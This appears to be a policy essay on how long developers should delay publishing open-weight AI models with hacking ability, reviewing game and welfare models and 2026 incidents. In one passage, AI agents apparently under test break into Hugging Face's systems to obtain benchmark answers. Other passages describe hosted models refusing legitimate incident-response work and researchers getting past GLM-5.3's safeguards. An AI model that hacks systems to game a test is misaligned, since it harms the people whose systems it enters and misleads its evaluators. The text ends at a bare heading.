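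President Trump signed an order in June that lets US officials examine certain models up to 30 days before release, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). Companies would submit models voluntarily, and only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability would qualify. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, reported the exemption for open models from three people familiar with the policy, which the White House had not published.

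The review thus covers only models that a developer can still withdraw. This made some sense in early August, when open models were clearly weaker at hacking, and Xinhua reports that officials might include open models later if they improve sharply. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 ten days after the White House showed companies the framework. Even a review that included open models would not have covered GLM-5.3, because Z.ai is Chinese and the scheme is American and voluntary.

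Export controls are compulsory, and the government has used them against hosted models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts how an order required a licence to give any foreigner access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so both models went offline in June. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only if they are applied at the right points. A similar order might keep an American company's weights private, but its Chinese competitors could still publish theirs.

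On October 16, China's government proposed export restrictions on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and it promises simplified licensing for open-source exports. Even simplified licensing could delay a model's first release, depending on how officials apply it. But the draft is meant to control what leaves the country, and it gives open source special treatment, so it is unlikely to delay releases for long.

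None of these measures requires a developer to host a model before publishing its weights. The American review comes closest to a common waiting period, but it is voluntary, lasts at most 30 days and reportedly excludes open models.

Developers could try to agree on a delay, though competitors who jointly hold back a product may break antitrust law. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, published in October 2026, proposes giving American laboratories the legal protection they want so that they can cooperate against security threats. In return, they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

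The proposal is mainly meant to get more American weights published, and the evaluation is the only part that would delay a release. Unlike any current measure, the proposal would bind several leading developers to the same procedure. But it would not cover the Chinese companies that publish most of the strongest open models, so one of them could still release a substitute while an American laboratory waits for its evaluation.

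## A game model of how long defenders should have the model first

In *The Oracle's Gambit*, a July 2026 paper that appeared at the GameSec conference in October, Landolt and colleagues calculate how long defenders should have a new AI model before attackers do. For Claude Mythos Preview, they get 24 weeks (168 days), somewhat longer than the 143 days before GLM-5.3's weights were due. The paper explains well why a head start can help, but the 168-day figure is much less reliable, and one change to the set-up halves it.

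### The race over a flaw

The game has three players: a laboratory, a defender and an attacker. The laboratory moves first by choosing a window of *W* weeks during which only the defender has the laboratory's new AI model. The attacker has only the previous generation until the window ends, when it gets the new model too. A window of zero weeks is an immediate public release. The laboratory can also choose an embargo, which keeps the new model from both sides for all 48 weeks of the game.

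The defender and the attacker then race over one or more flaws in a piece of software. Each week, each side can attempt one step on one flaw. If the attempt fails, that player can try again the next week. The defender has to detect the flaw, build a patch, test it, ship it and wait while users install it. Shipping takes a week but always succeeds. The attacker only has to detect the flaw and build an exploit, and can then attack every week. Once the defender ships a patch, the attacker can also work backwards from it to an exploit, without having found the flaw independently.

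An attack on software that nobody has patched does one unit of damage a week. After a patch ships, the damage falls by about 0.11 units each week and reaches zero after nine weeks. The nine weeks come from the software sector's 63-day average repair time in the security company Edgescan's *2025 Vulnerability Statistics Report* (2025).

A player's chance of completing a step in a given week depends on which AI model that player has. These are the estimates Landolt and colleagues used for the step up to Mythos Preview:

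| Step | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the flaw (either side) | 22% | 31% |
| Build an exploit | 14% | 26% |
| Turn a shipped patch into an exploit | 17% | 29% |
| Build a patch | 24% | 31% |
| Test a patch | 29% | 37% |

A step with a weekly success probability of *p* takes 1/*p* weeks on average. If both sides have Mythos Preview and there is only one flaw, the attacker needs 1/0.31 + 1/0.26 weeks, or about 7, to build an exploit. The defender needs 1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1 weeks, or about 10, to ship a patch. An attacker with only Opus 4.6 needs about 12 weeks, so the patch comes out first.

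On those rounded averages, an attacker with Mythos Preview has three weeks to attack completely unpatched software, then keeps attacking while users install the patch, and does about 8 units of damage in total. An attacker who starts in week 12 does about 3. These figures leave out luck and attacks reverse-engineered from the patch. In the full game, which includes both, the average gain from a head start with one flaw is smaller, about 2.2 units.

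### Why better AI for everyone doesn't help much

Landolt and colleagues first consider the case where both sides always have the same AI model. As that model improves from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks (apparently the share of weeks in which the attacker strikes) rises from 0.27 to 0.34. The defender's welfare, which is negative because it consists of losses, barely changes, from −13.79 to −13.22. The defender ships patches sooner, but the attacker also starts sooner, and users still take nine weeks to install each patch.

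The paper attributes this mainly to the defender's longer path, but its estimates suggest another cause. With GPT-4o on both sides, the defender would ship a patch after about 35 weeks on average, and the attacker would build an exploit after about 39. The attacker gets ahead only with the newer models, because the weekly chance of building an exploit rises from 4% to 26%, much faster than the chance of building a patch. If future models improved more at patching than at exploitation, giving everyone the same model might be better for defenders than it is here.

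A head start helps because it gives the defender a newer model than the attacker has. If the attacker had only Opus 4.6 for the whole game, the defender's welfare would rise from −13.22 to −9.47. An embargo doesn't produce this benefit because it leaves both sides with the older model.

### Choosing the window

The laboratory picks the window that gives the highest value of

*U*(*W*) = *u*(*W*) − *cW*.

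Here *u*(*W*) is the defender's welfare with a window of *W* weeks. It is the expected damage over the 48 weeks, counted as negative, minus a small penalty for each action the defender takes. The other term is the penalty for delay, where *c* is 0.05 for each week the laboratory keeps the model from the attacker.

To calculate *u*(*W*), Landolt and colleagues start with the last week of the game and work out the best move for each side in every possible position. They use those answers to solve the week before, and so on back to the first week. They repeat this for every possible window and compare the results.

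With two flaws, the best window for the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview is 24 weeks. It improves the defender's welfare by 3.48 units over immediate release and lowers the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27, the same frequency as when both sides had GPT-4o. The laboratory stops at 24 weeks because keeping the attacker on Opus 4.6 for the other 24 would add only about 0.27 units of welfare, less than the delay penalty of 24 × 0.05 = 1.2.

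Even a head start of the best length reduces the defender's losses by only about a quarter compared with immediate release, and many attacks still succeed.

### How the assumptions move the 168 days

The number of flaws makes the biggest visible difference to the best window. With one flaw instead of two, it is about 12 weeks, or 84 days. By that standard, defenders had far more time than they needed before GLM-5.3. The window is longer with two flaws because each side can work on only one flaw a week, so the second adds to the defender's queue. Landolt and colleagues model at most three flaws, since the number of possible positions grows exponentially with the number of flaws, and report best windows only for one and two.

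Real defenders face thousands of flaws, but they also have thousands of teams working in parallel, so the relevant number is closer to the backlog per team than to the total. Mozilla's staff cleared their Firefox backlog within weeks, but the best window for a volunteer's project with 45 unread reports could be much longer than 24 weeks.

The penalty for delay is the most arbitrary input. Landolt and colleagues had no public data on it, so they tried a range of values. The laboratory waits as long as it can when the penalty is low enough and releases immediately when it is high enough. They chose 0.05 because it lies between those extremes. This is a sensible way to study a trade-off, but it more or less builds in an intermediate delay as the answer. They also found the middle range using two invented AI models with weekly success rates of 64% and 74%, about twice the rates they later used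 for Mythos Preview.

A weekly cost of 0.05 means that keeping a model private for 20 weeks is as bad as one week of attacks on one completely unpatched flaw. A higher cost makes the best waiting period shorter. A 24-week wait gains an average of 0.145 units a week, so at any higher weekly cost it would be worse than immediate release, though a shorter wait might still be worthwhile. Some head start remained best across the range of costs the researchers examined for this release, and that conclusion is better supported than any particular length.

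The formula also has the laboratory count the defender's losses in full, which a real company may not do. Landolt and colleagues acknowledge that a laboratory's private costs could lead it to choose a window shorter than is best for society.

### Success rates from a panel of language models

The estimates of how likely Mythos Preview is to build an exploit in a given week came from five security experts, including a malware specialist and a compliance officer, all simulated by OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Nobody has measured this likelihood. The procedure imitates the *Delphi method*, which RAND developed in the 1950s. In that method, experts give estimates separately, read an anonymous summary of each other's reasons, and then revise their answers.

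*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) tested this approach by hiding one AI system's score on a hacking benchmark and asking a panel to estimate it from the other systems' scores. Panels using GPT-5.1 were off by about five percentage points on average, but the ranges that panelists considered plausible contained the true score only 39–80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. On one benchmark, the largest errors came when the hidden system was better than every system the panel had seen. Estimates about a model as far ahead as Mythos Preview may have the same problem, although in that case the panel could read the model's test results.

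Benchmark scores are also easier to estimate than weekly success rates against real software, which can't be checked against a known answer. Some of the panel's estimated rates look much too low. The panel gave Mythos Preview a 29% chance of turning a patch into an exploit in a week, yet GLM-5.3 took less than two days for each of its attacks on Firefox in Epoch AI's later experiment. Landolt and colleagues found that this rate had little effect on their results. But if the other rates are also too low, both sides would finish sooner and the best window would probably be shorter.

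Other evidence suggests a longer window. Larger jumps between AI models lengthen the best window, and the panel may have underestimated this jump. Its estimate of the chance of detecting a flaw rose only from 22% to 31%, whereas Mozilla's searches found 22 flaws with Opus 4.6 and then 271 with Mythos Preview. Those searches may have differed in effort, so the comparison is rough.

To test how much the panel's uncertainty mattered, Landolt and colleagues solved the one-flaw game 150 times for each new generation of AI, varying the success rates at random around the panel's estimates.

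| New generation of AI | Runs in which a head start was best | Median window | Middle 80% of windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o4-mini | 87% | 25 weeks | 8–36 weeks |
| o4-mini to Claude Opus 4.5 | 85% | 19 weeks | 9–25 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | 80% | 11 weeks | 2–15 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview | 95% | 12 weeks | 9–15 weeks |

This supports the general case for a head start, but the runs varied the rates only as much as the five experts disagreed. Those experts were copies of the same language model, so they could easily share a mistake. The 24-week result has no comparable range because the researchers ran this test with one flaw.

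### Slow installation and early rivals

The installation rate is the only input that comes directly from industry data, but the 63-day figure doesn't quite match installation time in the game. In the game, users install a patch at a steady pace over nine weeks, so the average user waits four and a half weeks. If the average wait were nine weeks, installation at a steady pace would take eighteen weeks, a rate of about 0.06 a week. However, Edgescan starts counting when somebody detects the flaw, so the 63 days may include time spent building and testing a repair, which the game counts separately.

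Software companies were also the fastest of the 14 sectors Edgescan studied, while construction companies took 104 days on average. At firms with more than 1,000 employees, 45.4% of the flaws found within a year remained open, so assuming that everyone installs a patch within nine weeks is optimistic. Edgescan's *Vulnerability Statistics Report 2026* (2026) gives a figure of 37% for large firms and a lower software average of 53 days. If installation is slower, defenders probably need a longer window, since each patch has to ship earlier to protect the same number of machines by a given date. But the paper gives no best window for other installation rates.

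A more serious problem with the 168-day result is the assumption that the attacker can't get a rival model during the window. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23, 2026, 16 days after Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, and offered it through its API the next day, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were well above the earlier trend in hacking ability. GPT-5.5 completed a simulated attack on a company network in three of ten attempts, compared with six of ten for a later version of Mythos Preview. OpenAI's safeguards still restricted attackers' access to GPT-5.5's full abilities, so its release narrowed the gap between attackers and defenders without necessarily closing it.

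The defenders' head start ends when an equivalent open-weight model is released, so if that release date is known, the best window can't extend past it. UK AISI's measured lag of four to seven months is about 17 to 30 weeks, so a 24-week window could easily outlast the laboratory's lead. When the date is uncertain, the later weeks are worth less because a rival model may already be out. In Commey's model, where attackers can find substitutes, the best window shrinks towards zero as they find them faster.

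The effects of the other simplifications are less certain. Each player can see the other's exact progress, so the defender can work on the most urgent flaw first. Real defenders don't have this information and might need longer. The game's attacker cares only about doing damage, whereas real criminals have costs and would attack less, so waiting would bring less benefit than the game suggests. The game also has only one defender, who has the new model from the first day, so it doesn't cover software whose maintainers never got access.

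### Hosted access and published weights

The game does not include a public API with safeguards. The attacker has only the old model until the window ends, and can then use all the abilities of the new one. Anthropic took a middle course when it released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 63 days after announcing Glasswing. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) described Fable 5 as a Mythos-class model with safeguards that prevent ordinary users from hacking infrastructure.

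Representing this would require a third level of attacker ability, somewhere between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. If the safeguards worked well, a developer could open the API early and keep most of the gap between attackers and defenders. Delaying the release of the weights would also do less harm, since most customers could already use the model. Both effects would favour a longer closed period than the game suggests. But if attackers could easily bypass the safeguards, the head start would effectively end when the API opened. Landolt and colleagues list safeguards and competition between laboratories as possible extensions.

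For a developer of open models, the larger omission is that the game covers only access to the model and doesn't treat having the weights separately. Its final stage, when attackers can use everything, resembles an open-weight release to attackers with enough hardware to run the model. But the game doesn't distinguish between giving the defender an API key and giving it a copy of the weights, even though only the copy could leak permanently. The game also leaves out what attackers could do by fine-tuning the model.

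The game also ends after 48 weeks and has only a few flaws, all present from the start. People who download the weights can keep them for years and use them to search software written long after the release. A 24-week head start might let defenders repair most of the flaws that exist when it begins, but not the ones programmers introduce after the weights are public.

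## A welfare model of who is delayed when weights are withheld

In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey drops Landolt and colleagues' assumption that attackers have to wait for the laboratory to release its weights. Attackers may instead steal the weights, distil a hosted model, buy access through an intermediary or download a rival's release. Defenders may find a substitute too, but perhaps more slowly, since a volunteer maintainer has fewer options than a state agency. If so, withholding a model delays defenders for longer than it delays the attackers it was meant to stop.

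### Four policies and three groups

Commey compares four policies for a laboratory that already has a useful but dangerous AI model:

1. controlled access, in which the laboratory keeps the weights and offers the model only through its own servers or to approved users;
2. defenders first, in which selected defenders get the model early and the weights become public after a set window;
3. immediate publication of the weights with safeguards, such as trained refusals;
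4. immediate publication with minimal restrictions.

GLM-5.3's two weeks with security partners fit the defenders-first policy. Moonshot released Kimi K3 through a public API and then published the weights. None of the four policies describes that sequence, so the results apply to it only indirectly.

The policies affect three groups. Skilled attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can look for substitutes and remove safeguards. Opportunistic attackers have little money or expertise and act mainly when access is easy. Scattered defenders are the many independent maintainers and organisations that each protect some part of the world's software.

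Commey gives each policy a score, called *welfare*:

*W* = ∫ e^(−*rt*) [*b*(*t*) − *H*(*t*)] d*t* − *I*.

Here *b* is the yearly benefit of access, including privacy and competition, and *H* is the expected yearly harm. The integral adds up benefit minus harm over all future time, with later years counting for less. At Commey's discount rate *r* of 0.35, a harm one year away counts about 70% as much as the same harm today. *I* is a one-off penalty for making an irreversible release. Commey chose all the baseline numbers to illustrate the model and did not estimate them from data.

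### Who finds a substitute first

Each group has a *substitution rate* that stays constant over time, and its average wait for a substitute is one divided by that rate. Commey's baseline rate is 0.95 a year for skilled attackers, which means an average wait of just over a year, and 0.70 a year for scattered defenders, which means about 17 months.

His first result is that restriction gives skilled attackers more time with the capability than it gives defenders if and only if the attackers' substitution rate is higher. A group with rate *s* can expect *s* ÷ [*r*(*s* + *r*)] discounted years of access, which rises with *s*. At the baseline, attackers get 2.09 discounted years and defenders get 1.90, a difference of about two months.

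This follows almost directly from the set-up, and Commey calls his results elementary. They are still useful because they show what somebody would have to measure before claiming that a delay helps either side. The baseline rates also give the share of each group that would have found a substitute by a certain date:

| Group | After two weeks | After six months | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled attackers | 4% | 38% | 61% |
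| Scattered defenders | 3% | 30% | 50% |
| Opportunistic attackers | About 0% | About 0% | About 0% |

Publishing the weights gives the capability to everyone who doesn't yet have it. After a year, that group includes 39% of skilled attackers and 50% of defenders, so publication helps defenders more if both groups find the model equally useful. It also gives the capability to nearly all opportunistic attackers, which is the main reason Commey does not conclude that laboratories should publish.

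The imbalance is also tiny for short waits, with only about one percentage point separating skilled attackers from defenders after two weeks. Z.ai's two-week delay therefore can't have put defenders at much of a disadvantage in this way. The argument that withholding hurts defenders more than attackers is an argument against waiting a year or more, or never releasing the weights.

The argument also depends on how the substitute arrives. Commey treats each group's search as independent of the other's. That makes sense for theft and for black-market access, which honest defenders won't use. It makes much less sense when a rival publishes an equivalent model, because attackers and defenders can download it on the same day. Defenders may still take longer to find the hardware or get permission to use it. But if most substitutes are rival releases, as the recent Chinese models suggest, the rates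 at which the two groups find substitutes may be closer together than in Commey's baseline.

They could even go in the opposite direction. In one of Commey's counterexamples, defenders find substitutes much faster than attackers, and after a year publication adds 3.7 times as much capability to attackers as to defenders. In another, attackers find substitutes faster but get five times as much use out of the model as defenders do, and publication again helps attackers more.

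### The chance that protection comes first

For the defenders-first policy, Commey calculates the chance that the early access does its job. Selected defenders have to get protection in place before skilled attackers find a substitute and before the laboratory publishes the weights. Let *m* be the rate at which defenders deploy protection, *s* the attackers' substitution rate and *t* the length of the window in years. (The letters *m* and *s* stand for rates here, not for months.)

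Think of a race between the defenders and the attackers. The chance that at least one side finishes within the window is 1 − e^(−(*m*+*s*)*t*). If one of them does, the chance that the defenders finished first is their share of the combined rate, *m*/(*m*+*s*). Multiplying the two gives

[*m*/(*m*+*s*)] × [1 − e^(−(*m*+*s*)*t*)].

Commey's baseline for *m* is 2.5 a year, so defenders take about 146 days on average. The table combines this with two rates for attackers, his baseline and a faster rate of 2.4 a year. At the faster rate, a substitute arrives after five months on average, in line with the open-closed lags of 2026.

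| Window | Substitute after 12½ months on average (*s* = 0.95) | Substitute after 5 months on average (*s* = 2.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 9% | 9% |
| Six months | 60% | 47% |
| One year | 70% | 51% |
| No end date | 72% | 51% |

With the faster substitute, defenders never have more than a 51% chance, however long the window is. Most of the benefit comes in the first six months, and the next six add only four percentage points.

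The two-week figures barely change with the attackers' rate, because rivals rarely catch up that quickly. A very short window is limited by how fast defenders work. If they took 63 days on average, the repair time that Landolt and colleagues use, *m* would be about 5.8. With *s* at 2.4, the chance would then roughly double to 19% for two weeks and rise to 70% for six months. Making defenders faster also raises the highest chance any window can reach, which extending the window can't do. For this reason, Commey recommends tying the window to completed protection. In his extreme case, where defenders take two years on average and attackers three months, even a one-year window works only 11% of the time.

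The assumption of constant rates distorts these figures. It implies that a defender who is still working is as likely to finish on the first day as on the hundredth. Real repairs go through several stages, so almost no defender would finish in two weeks, and 9% is probably too high. The assumption also makes a rival's release as likely in the first week as in any later week before it happens. If the rival's release came after exactly five months, instead of five months on average, defenders would have a 65% chance of finishing before it with any window at least that long.

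The formula also describes one typical deployment by one chosen defender. A 60% chance doesn't mean 60% of the world's software is safe, because most organisations aren't among those chosen. Commey leaves out patches that don't work and leaks from the chosen defenders, and including either would lower the figures.

### Which policy wins in the simulation

At the baseline, the best policy is to give defenders the model first and publish it after 1.72 years. This scores −1.067, slightly better than immediate publication with safeguards at −1.112. Controlled access scores −1.459 and minimal restriction −1.955. The scores have no natural unit, so only the differences matter. Commey warns against treating 1.72 years as a recommendation, partly because he did not allow windows longer than two years.

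Little of the winning policy's advantage comes from the head start. On the baseline numbers, waiting 1.72 years instead of publishing immediately saves 0.27 by postponing opportunistic misuse and 0.17 by postponing the loss from an irreversible release. It also forgoes 0.22 in benefits from the published weights and incurs a separate delay penalty of 0.17. The net gain of about 0.05 accounts for the whole advantage, since the harm from skilled attackers is about the same under either policy.

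This is partly because the baseline for immediate publication assumes that every defender can use the model effectively from the first moment, while selected defenders need 146 days on average to turn early access into protection. That assumption is hard to believe after maintainers struggled for months to patch the flaws that Project Glasswing found. Commey tests it separately by adding delays of up to nine months after publication. Immediate publication with safeguards then beats the defenders-first policy only if defenders put the model to effective use sooner than skilled attackers do.

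To see how the ranking changes, Commey varies thirteen of his inputs together, including the substitution rates, the amount of opportunistic misuse and the benefits of openness. He spreads 2,048 combinations evenly across the ranges he considers and finds the best policy for each. He then repeats the exercise with wider ranges:

| Best policy | Main ranges | Wider ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate publication with safeguards | 43.6% | 33.4% |
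| Defenders first | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Immediate publication, minimal restrictions | 6.8% | 10.6% |

The percentages only count combinations, and nobody knows how likely each combination is, so the first figure doesn't mean there is a 43.6% chance that laboratories should publish immediately. The percentages also change with the ranges that Commey chose. Controlled access wins 7.7% of combinations with narrower ranges and 32.3% with wider ones. Many results are also close. In the main set, the defenders-first policy wins 642 combinations, 118 of them by less than 0.01.

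The simulation is more informative about which inputs matter. Controlled access comes out ahead in 25.3% of combinations when skilled attackers are in the slowest quarter of the range, and in 12.9% when they are in the fastest. That share rises from 2.5% to 38.2% as opportunistic misuse goes from the lowest quarter to the highest. So who is delayed, the question in Commey's title, affects the answer less than how much harm casual attackers would do. The benefits of openness also matter a great deal, since the share for controlled access falls from 31.5% to 6.5% as they go from the low end of their range to the high end.

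Much also depends on how well the safeguards in published weights work. Commey assumes in his baseline that they deter 62% of opportunistic misuse. With his other baseline numbers unchanged, immediate publication with safeguards beats controlled access only if the safeguards deter more than about 42%. Anthropic's researchers got past GLM-5.3's safeguards with simple techniques 64–100% of the time. That range isn't directly comparable to Commey's figure, because some people give up after one refusal, but 62% still looks optimistic for GLM-5.3. Without useful safeguards, immediate publication goes from winning most often in the simulation to being one of the worst options.

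### The Hugging Face incident

Supporters of open weights can cite an actual case in which restrictions hindered defenders. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, leaving a log of more than 17,000 actions. The company's responders wanted to use AI to reconstruct what had happened, identify which credentials the agents had touched, and separate real damage from decoys.

The responders first tried leading models through commercial APIs. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the providers' safeguards could not distinguish responders from attackers, so they blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands and malicious code. The team instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours work that would usually take days. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, dates the attack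 to July 9–13 and reports that Anthropic's Opus and Fable refused much of the work.

The incident shows that safeguards on hosted models can obstruct legitimate security work when speed matters most. Local weights also let the company keep the log, which referred to stolen credentials, in-house. Better safeguards on hosted models wouldn't provide that advantage.

Timing also mattered, because Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 only in mid-June. If it had kept the model on its own servers for the first two months, Hugging Face would have had to choose between an older open model and sending its logs to Z.ai. An older model might have been good enough, since reading a log is probably easier than writing an exploit, but nobody has run that comparison. Commey points out that nobody measured how often the hosted models refused or how much GLM-5.2 contributed.

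The incident is much weaker evidence on whether attackers find substitutes faster than defenders. Hugging Face didn't know at first what had attacked it, and suggested either a jailbroken hosted model or an open one. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) instead attributes the break-in mainly to an internal research model that the company was testing with reduced safeguards. The agents were trying to get the answers to ExploitGym, the hacking test they were taking. No criminal had found a substitute model, and no policy on publishing weights would have affected the attack.

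Hugging Face's own monitoring, which also used AI, detected the break-in without GLM-5.2. Rob T. Lee of the training company SANS, who co-wrote a review of the incident for security chiefs, notes that Hugging Face had contained the attack and started investigating before OpenAI contacted it.

Some people drew stronger conclusions from the case than Hugging Face did in its own disclosure. In *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026), David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, says the safeguards "actually impaired defensive security" and argues against limiting American models on tasks that Chinese ones will do. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, whose company's business depends on open models, says that they let defenders work "without asking anyone's permission". In its disclosure, however, the company said the episode was "not an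 argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advised defenders to have a tested model ready on their own machines before an attack.

A hosted service could also fix part of the problem by recognising legitimate responders. In SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, Diana Kelley, security chief at Noma Security, said that no leading provider offered responders a verified way around the safeguards. After the incident, OpenAI (2026) admitted Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which lets approved defenders use its models for security work. Commey proposes an emergency mode in which a provider approves a responder for one case, isolates the work and keeps a log for later review. This would deal with refusals, but the responder would still have to send its data to another company.

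For organisations that can't do that, Commey suggests a vetted model on their own machines. That would meet Hugging Face's needs without the developer having to publish the weights. But each copy could leak, and the developer would have to decide in advance which organisations should get one. Most companies don't expect to be the next victim and wouldn't apply. A published model is available to all of them, including those that nobody thought to approve.

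### The case for wide access

In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Joshua Saxe (2026) argues that restrictions make people much less safe. He writes that defenders greatly outnumber attackers, have far more computing power, and can check their software before releasing it. He adds that defenders have more reason to change how they work because they are already losing, whereas a skilled team of attackers can already break into any organisation using traditional methods and so gains less from AI.

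Saxe also thinks restriction doesn't reach the attackers it is meant to stop. Attackers have open models only a few months behind the closed ones, and they can remove the safeguards and train the models further for hacking. He expects serious attackers to avoid hosted models, where a dedicated team could spot and block them. He therefore wants hosted models with strong security abilities to be widely available under monitoring.

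His experience of earlier AI tools partly supports his view. By July 2026, software that could write convincing scam messages had been widely available for a few years, but attackers had not transformed their operations with it. This may only mean that existing scams already worked well. It is also weak evidence about the effects of a tool that finds unknown flaws in software, because finding them is a much rarer skill than writing emails.

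More defenders also help only if they can finish the work. When Anthropic sent thousands of reports to open-source maintainers, it mostly increased the backlog. Giving every company the same model might bring in more people to write and install patches, but it might also bring in more people who only send reports. In Commey's simulation, immediate publication with safeguards wins 26.8% of combinations, rising to 60.4% as he makes wider participation more productive for defence.

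One case also suggests that Saxe overestimates how much monitoring deters attackers from using hosted models. Uren describes research on a single hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with help from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both hosted. The attacks were only partly automated and needed a person with some expertise. A provider may eventually catch such a user.

He argues for publishing more American weights mainly because he worries that companies in democracies will run their systems on Chinese open models, which could execute commands on their servers under the indirect control of the Chinese government. He concedes that stronger American weights would give attackers more capability to use unobserved, but he considers dependence on China the greater danger. Even if he is right, an American developer could address this concern by publishing after a few months, as long as people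 would still choose its model over the Chinese ones by then.

CEPA, a Washington think tank, makes a similar case against restrictions, arguing that they at best delay determined attackers and at worst leave defenders behind. This is a fairly strong objection to keeping weights private forever, but a much weaker one to a closed period, because the developer is trying to achieve a delay. The harm to defenders depends mainly on whether they can use the model during that delay, and a public API or a large programme for defenders would give many of them access.

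### The reply from opportunistic misuse

Saxe and CEPA mostly have skilled attackers in mind, but the best argument for withholding weights concerns people who could never steal a model or build their own. Withholding them may stop these people almost completely, even if every intelligence agency already has a substitute.

Novices can do more with AI than their skills would suggest. In RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, researchers gave Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code a set of capture-the-flag hacking challenges. Their instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person stepped in only when the tool got stuck. Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. RAND cautions that tests like this don't measure how the same tools help defenders.

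Anthropic found something similar among real users when it studied 832 accounts it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on hacking. Orchestration, roughly the ability to get AI to coordinate the parts of an attack, separated the high-risk users from the low-risk ones, while technical skill no longer did. The sample includes only people Anthropic caught, and the most skilled attackers may be better at avoiding notice.

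Both findings weaken Commey's neat division between skilled and opportunistic attackers. They also come from hosted models, which novices can use even if nobody publishes weights. Publishing weights adds to the danger because nobody could then ban such users the way Anthropic banned these 832 accounts.

However, opportunistic attackers may have more access to substitutes than Commey supposes. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that underground markets sell jailbroken models, custom models and hacking services that use AI. If novices could buy an adequate substitute after two years on average, 39% would have one after a year, and publication would then give the capability to the other 61%. That would still be a larger increase than for skilled attackers or defenders under Commey's baseline numbers.

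How much this matters depends on the harm each new attacker does, which nobody has measured. A novice who can attack only old, badly protected systems may add little to the damage that professional criminals already cause. But schools, clinics and small firms often run such systems and are among the last to install patches.

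## Fixed dates or defence milestones: deciding when the wait ends

Schools, clinics and small firms are slow to install patches, so a developer that delays its weights partly for their sake needs a way to decide when it has waited long enough. It could use a *calendar trigger* and publish on a fixed date, or after a fixed number of months, regardless of what has happened by then. Or it could use a *milestone trigger* and publish once stated defences are in place. Moonshot used a calendar trigger for Kimi K3. Z.ai came a little closer to a milestone trigger with GLM-5.3 by promising to finish its safety assessments before release.

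### What people have proposed

Most proposals for delayed release don't say how long the delay should be. Casper and colleagues want developers to widen access gradually, watch for unexpected uses, and revise their safeguards and release plans before publishing. They focus largely on new forms of partial access. In *split deployment*, for example, users run some of the model's layers on their own machines while the developer keeps the rest, so nobody else can run the whole model. This is slow because the two parts exchange data for each word or piece of a word, and researchers don't yet know how easily attackers could reconstruct the missing layers. A developer could also publish an encrypted model that works only on inputs the developer has encrypted, but current methods can handle only tens of millions of parameters, and GLM-5.3 has 753 billion. Even if these techniques worked, the developer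 would still have to decide when to publish the complete, unencrypted model.

Özcan and colleagues would end the wait when there is evidence that a model is safe. They expect developers to go on publishing most models openly, but want them to have a staged-release plan ready for the most capable ones. If a model exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value, only vetted researchers could download it, much as they can apply for health data from the UK Biobank. Weights are harder to protect this way than the comparison suggests, and LLaMA's leaked after Meta shared them with approved researchers. Wider release would depend on "concrete, testable safety criteria", which government AI safety institutes would help to develop. The proposal has no time limit, and Özcan and colleagues accept that some models may never be safe enough to publish.

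Those criteria are mainly about the model. Commey looks at the defences outside it, and would end a defenders-first period once patches are tested, assets are protected, open-source components are covered, and organisations that couldn't otherwise ship a fix have received help.

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, proposes a broader version of this idea in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She argues against Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to keep dangerous models out of the wrong hands indefinitely. Toner objects that the cost of matching any given ability falls quickly. An ability that first needs a world-class computing cluster may run on a gaming chip a couple of years later, so a permanent ban would have to cover more and more people and would become less effective. She would instead make the most of the *adaptation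 buffer*, the time between a clear forecast of a dangerous ability and its wide availability. Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying open releases, and forecasters by giving earlier warning.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) recommends staged release because it gives society more time to adapt, which means reducing the harm from an AI ability without changing the ability or who has it. For example, better detection and prosecution of hackers might prevent an attempt to attack a hospital's computers, patches might make the attack fail, and backup power might keep patients alive if it succeeds. The paper also describes adaptation as a cycle in which people assess a risk, choose a response, carry it out and measure whether it helped. Tying release to a defence milestone requires that last step, which a fixed date allows developers to skip.

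Very few people propose a specific length for the delay. Toner reports that some advocates of strict controls, when she presses them, want to delay open releases "by a year or two", but she gives no calculation for that figure and doesn't adopt it. Commey warns against using his figure of 1.72 years as a recommendation. That leaves Landolt and colleagues' calculation of 168 days, or 84 with one software flaw instead of two. Anyone who picks a date today is therefore relying mostly on judgement.

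### The 90-day rule for software flaws

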